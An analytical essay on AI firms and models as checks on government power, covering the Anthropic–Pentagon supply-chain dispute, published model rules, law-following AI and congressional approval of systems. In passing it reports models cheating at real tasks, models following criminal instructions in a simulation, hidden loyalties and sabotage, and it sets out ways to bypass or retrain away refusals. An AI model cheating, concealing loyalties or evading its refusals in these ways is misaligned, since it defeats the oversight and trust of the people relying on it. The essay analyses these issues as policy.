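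The majority's reading of the 2018 law is very broad, because every AI company trains its models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under the majority's reading, a supplier could avoid the label mainly by accepting the department's terms. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

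The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Congress could also settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defence bill would bar the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

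### Written rules for models

Besides using contracts to limit what customers may do, AI companies can influence how their models behave through training. Several companies publish the rules they try to train into their models.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to treating the model as a gatekeeper. It notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether the action is done openly or in secret. The constitution forbids Claude outright to help with the most extreme seizures of power.

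Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector but may not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Its refusal therefore lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. The constitution covers only general-access models, so it leaves open how Anthropic should train a specialised version for the government.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models. The autumn 2025 version prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. It also tells models not to act as law enforcers, for example by reporting a user's wrongdoing on their own initiative. A model that follows the spec could refuse to draft charges against an editor, but it would not tell a reporter about the request, which a human clerk might do.

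Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements guard against software that acts on its own, but not necessarily against a ruler who controls it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

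Published rules are weak evidence of behaviour, since a model can choose the honest option in written dilemmas and still cheat at real tasks. The simulation in which most models often followed criminal instructions involved a company, so it does not show how they would respond to orders from a government.

The Department of Defense and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. Such tests are a sensible precaution against faulty or sabotaged software, but a ruler could use similar ones to find and buy a model that never refuses.

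### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and several co-authors have proposed that governments use only "law-following AI", designed to refuse unlawful orders. This would give refusal a firmer basis than a company's values, because elected legislators would have set the limits. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a wider field of "legal alignment", which also tries to make AI systems respect the values behind the law.

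O'Keefe uses a hypothetical AI system to show how gaps in the law could allow harm. The system combines purchased data, camera footage, mortgage applications and intelligence files, all lawfully collected. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. If officials use it only against the president's opponents, each step may be legal, and defendants rarely manage to prove that a prosecution was selective.

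The system also needs a way to determine what the law means. If it accepts the opinions of the president's own lawyers, the president can change its behaviour by replacing them. If it relies on its own reading, it becomes a kind of judge whom nobody appointed. Kolt adds that AI systems will increasingly help to write and interpret the law, including the rules that govern them. The scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether developers of military systems could build in legal limits that commanders cannot easily override, without those limits giving an enemy a weakness to exploit.

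### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe wants to deal with such gaps by having Congress approve particular systems, in five steps:

1. Congress lists protected uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. It bans AI from these uses by default, with civil and criminal penalties for officials and vendors who wilfully break the ban. It exempts testing and low-risk kinds of AI.
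3. The executive develops a system and sends Congress a proposal covering its design, test results, safeguards, users and permitted uses.
4. The two branches negotiate changes. Congress might add an expiry date or regular reports, or make the approval void if the agency drops a safeguard.
5. Congress approves that system by an ordinary law, and specifies which later modifications are allowed.

This would let legislators reject a system for reasons they could not have written into a general rule. O'Keefe compares this to a confirmation hearing, where senators consider a nominee's character as well as qualifications. The argument for it is that one system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head.

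The comparison with Senate confirmation is weakest after approval. A confirmed official can change their mind but remains the same person, whereas a new version of Claude is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one. Congress would have to decide when an update needs another vote. Frequent votes would leave agencies with outdated software, while a loose rule would let agencies change an approved system into one Congress never saw.

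Many people doubt that a divided and unpopular Congress could judge complex technology, or would approve anything at all. O'Keefe replies that the alternative is worse and that early Congresses set even soldiers' daily rations. He proposes a research office with its own AI experts, split between majority and minority staff so that each party has advisers it trusts.

Deadlock in Congress would be less dangerous under O'Keefe's default ban than in an emergency. When Congress failed to override Trump's vetoes in 2019, his border emergency continued. Under the ban, the AI would stay switched off if Congress did nothing, so deadlock would mean losing useful systems. A majority loyal to the president is a greater threat to the plan, because it could approve whatever the president wanted, as El Salvador's assembly has done with each extension of the country's state of exception.

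### Removing the new gatekeepers

Abolition, bypass and capture all work on these gatekeepers, as the next table shows.

| Gatekeeper | Abolition | Bypass | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's terms | Exclude the vendor | Buy from a vendor with looser terms | Press the company to accept "any lawful use" |
| The model's trained refusals | Require models without them | Switch to a model that obeys | Retrain the model |
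| Approval by Congress | Repeal the requirement | Call the deployment a test | Rely on a loyal majority |

The Trump administration tried abolition, bypass and capture on Anthropic's terms within a few days. Hegseth first attempted capture with an ultimatum. When that failed, he excluded the company, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

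Bypass is the easiest method because suppliers compete. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would refuse a certain order nine times out of ten, independently of the others. If the order required all five models to comply, it would go through once in 100,000 attempts. But the government needs only one to comply, which would happen about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). Each additional supplier therefore makes the order more likely to go through, unlike each additional official in a chain of approval. A government could also avoid suppliers altogether by retraining an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

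Switching suppliers takes time, which gives the current one some protection. The department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. A supplier's employees may also object. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

### Whether refusal needs a mandate

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei is indeed unelected, and a company that can refuse surveillance work could also refuse to help collect taxes from its owners. The law defines a juror's role and limits it to one case, whereas a company writes its own terms and may apply them to every agency that uses its product.

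But a company can decline to sell something to the government without stopping the government from getting it elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal left the department free to use another model, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors to choose from. The objection would be much stronger if one company had no real competitors, or if agencies depended on its model too heavily to switch. It would also be stronger against a company that concealed its limits, or a model with a hidden loyalty, because voters and officials cannot respond to a refusal they don't know about.

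A model that refuses a plainly illegal order needs no separate mandate, since the law already binds the official who gave it. Anthropic's two limits are harder to defend this way because they also cover lawful uses. The company's warning that Claude is unreliable in autonomous weapons is the kind of advice any supplier might give about its product. Its argument that surveillance law is out of date is political, and Congress should settle it.

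Until Congress does, a company that agrees to "any lawful use" relies largely on the department's own lawyers to say what is lawful, and courts may never hear about a secret operation. The department's lawyers include the military lawyers whose chiefs Hegseth replaced.
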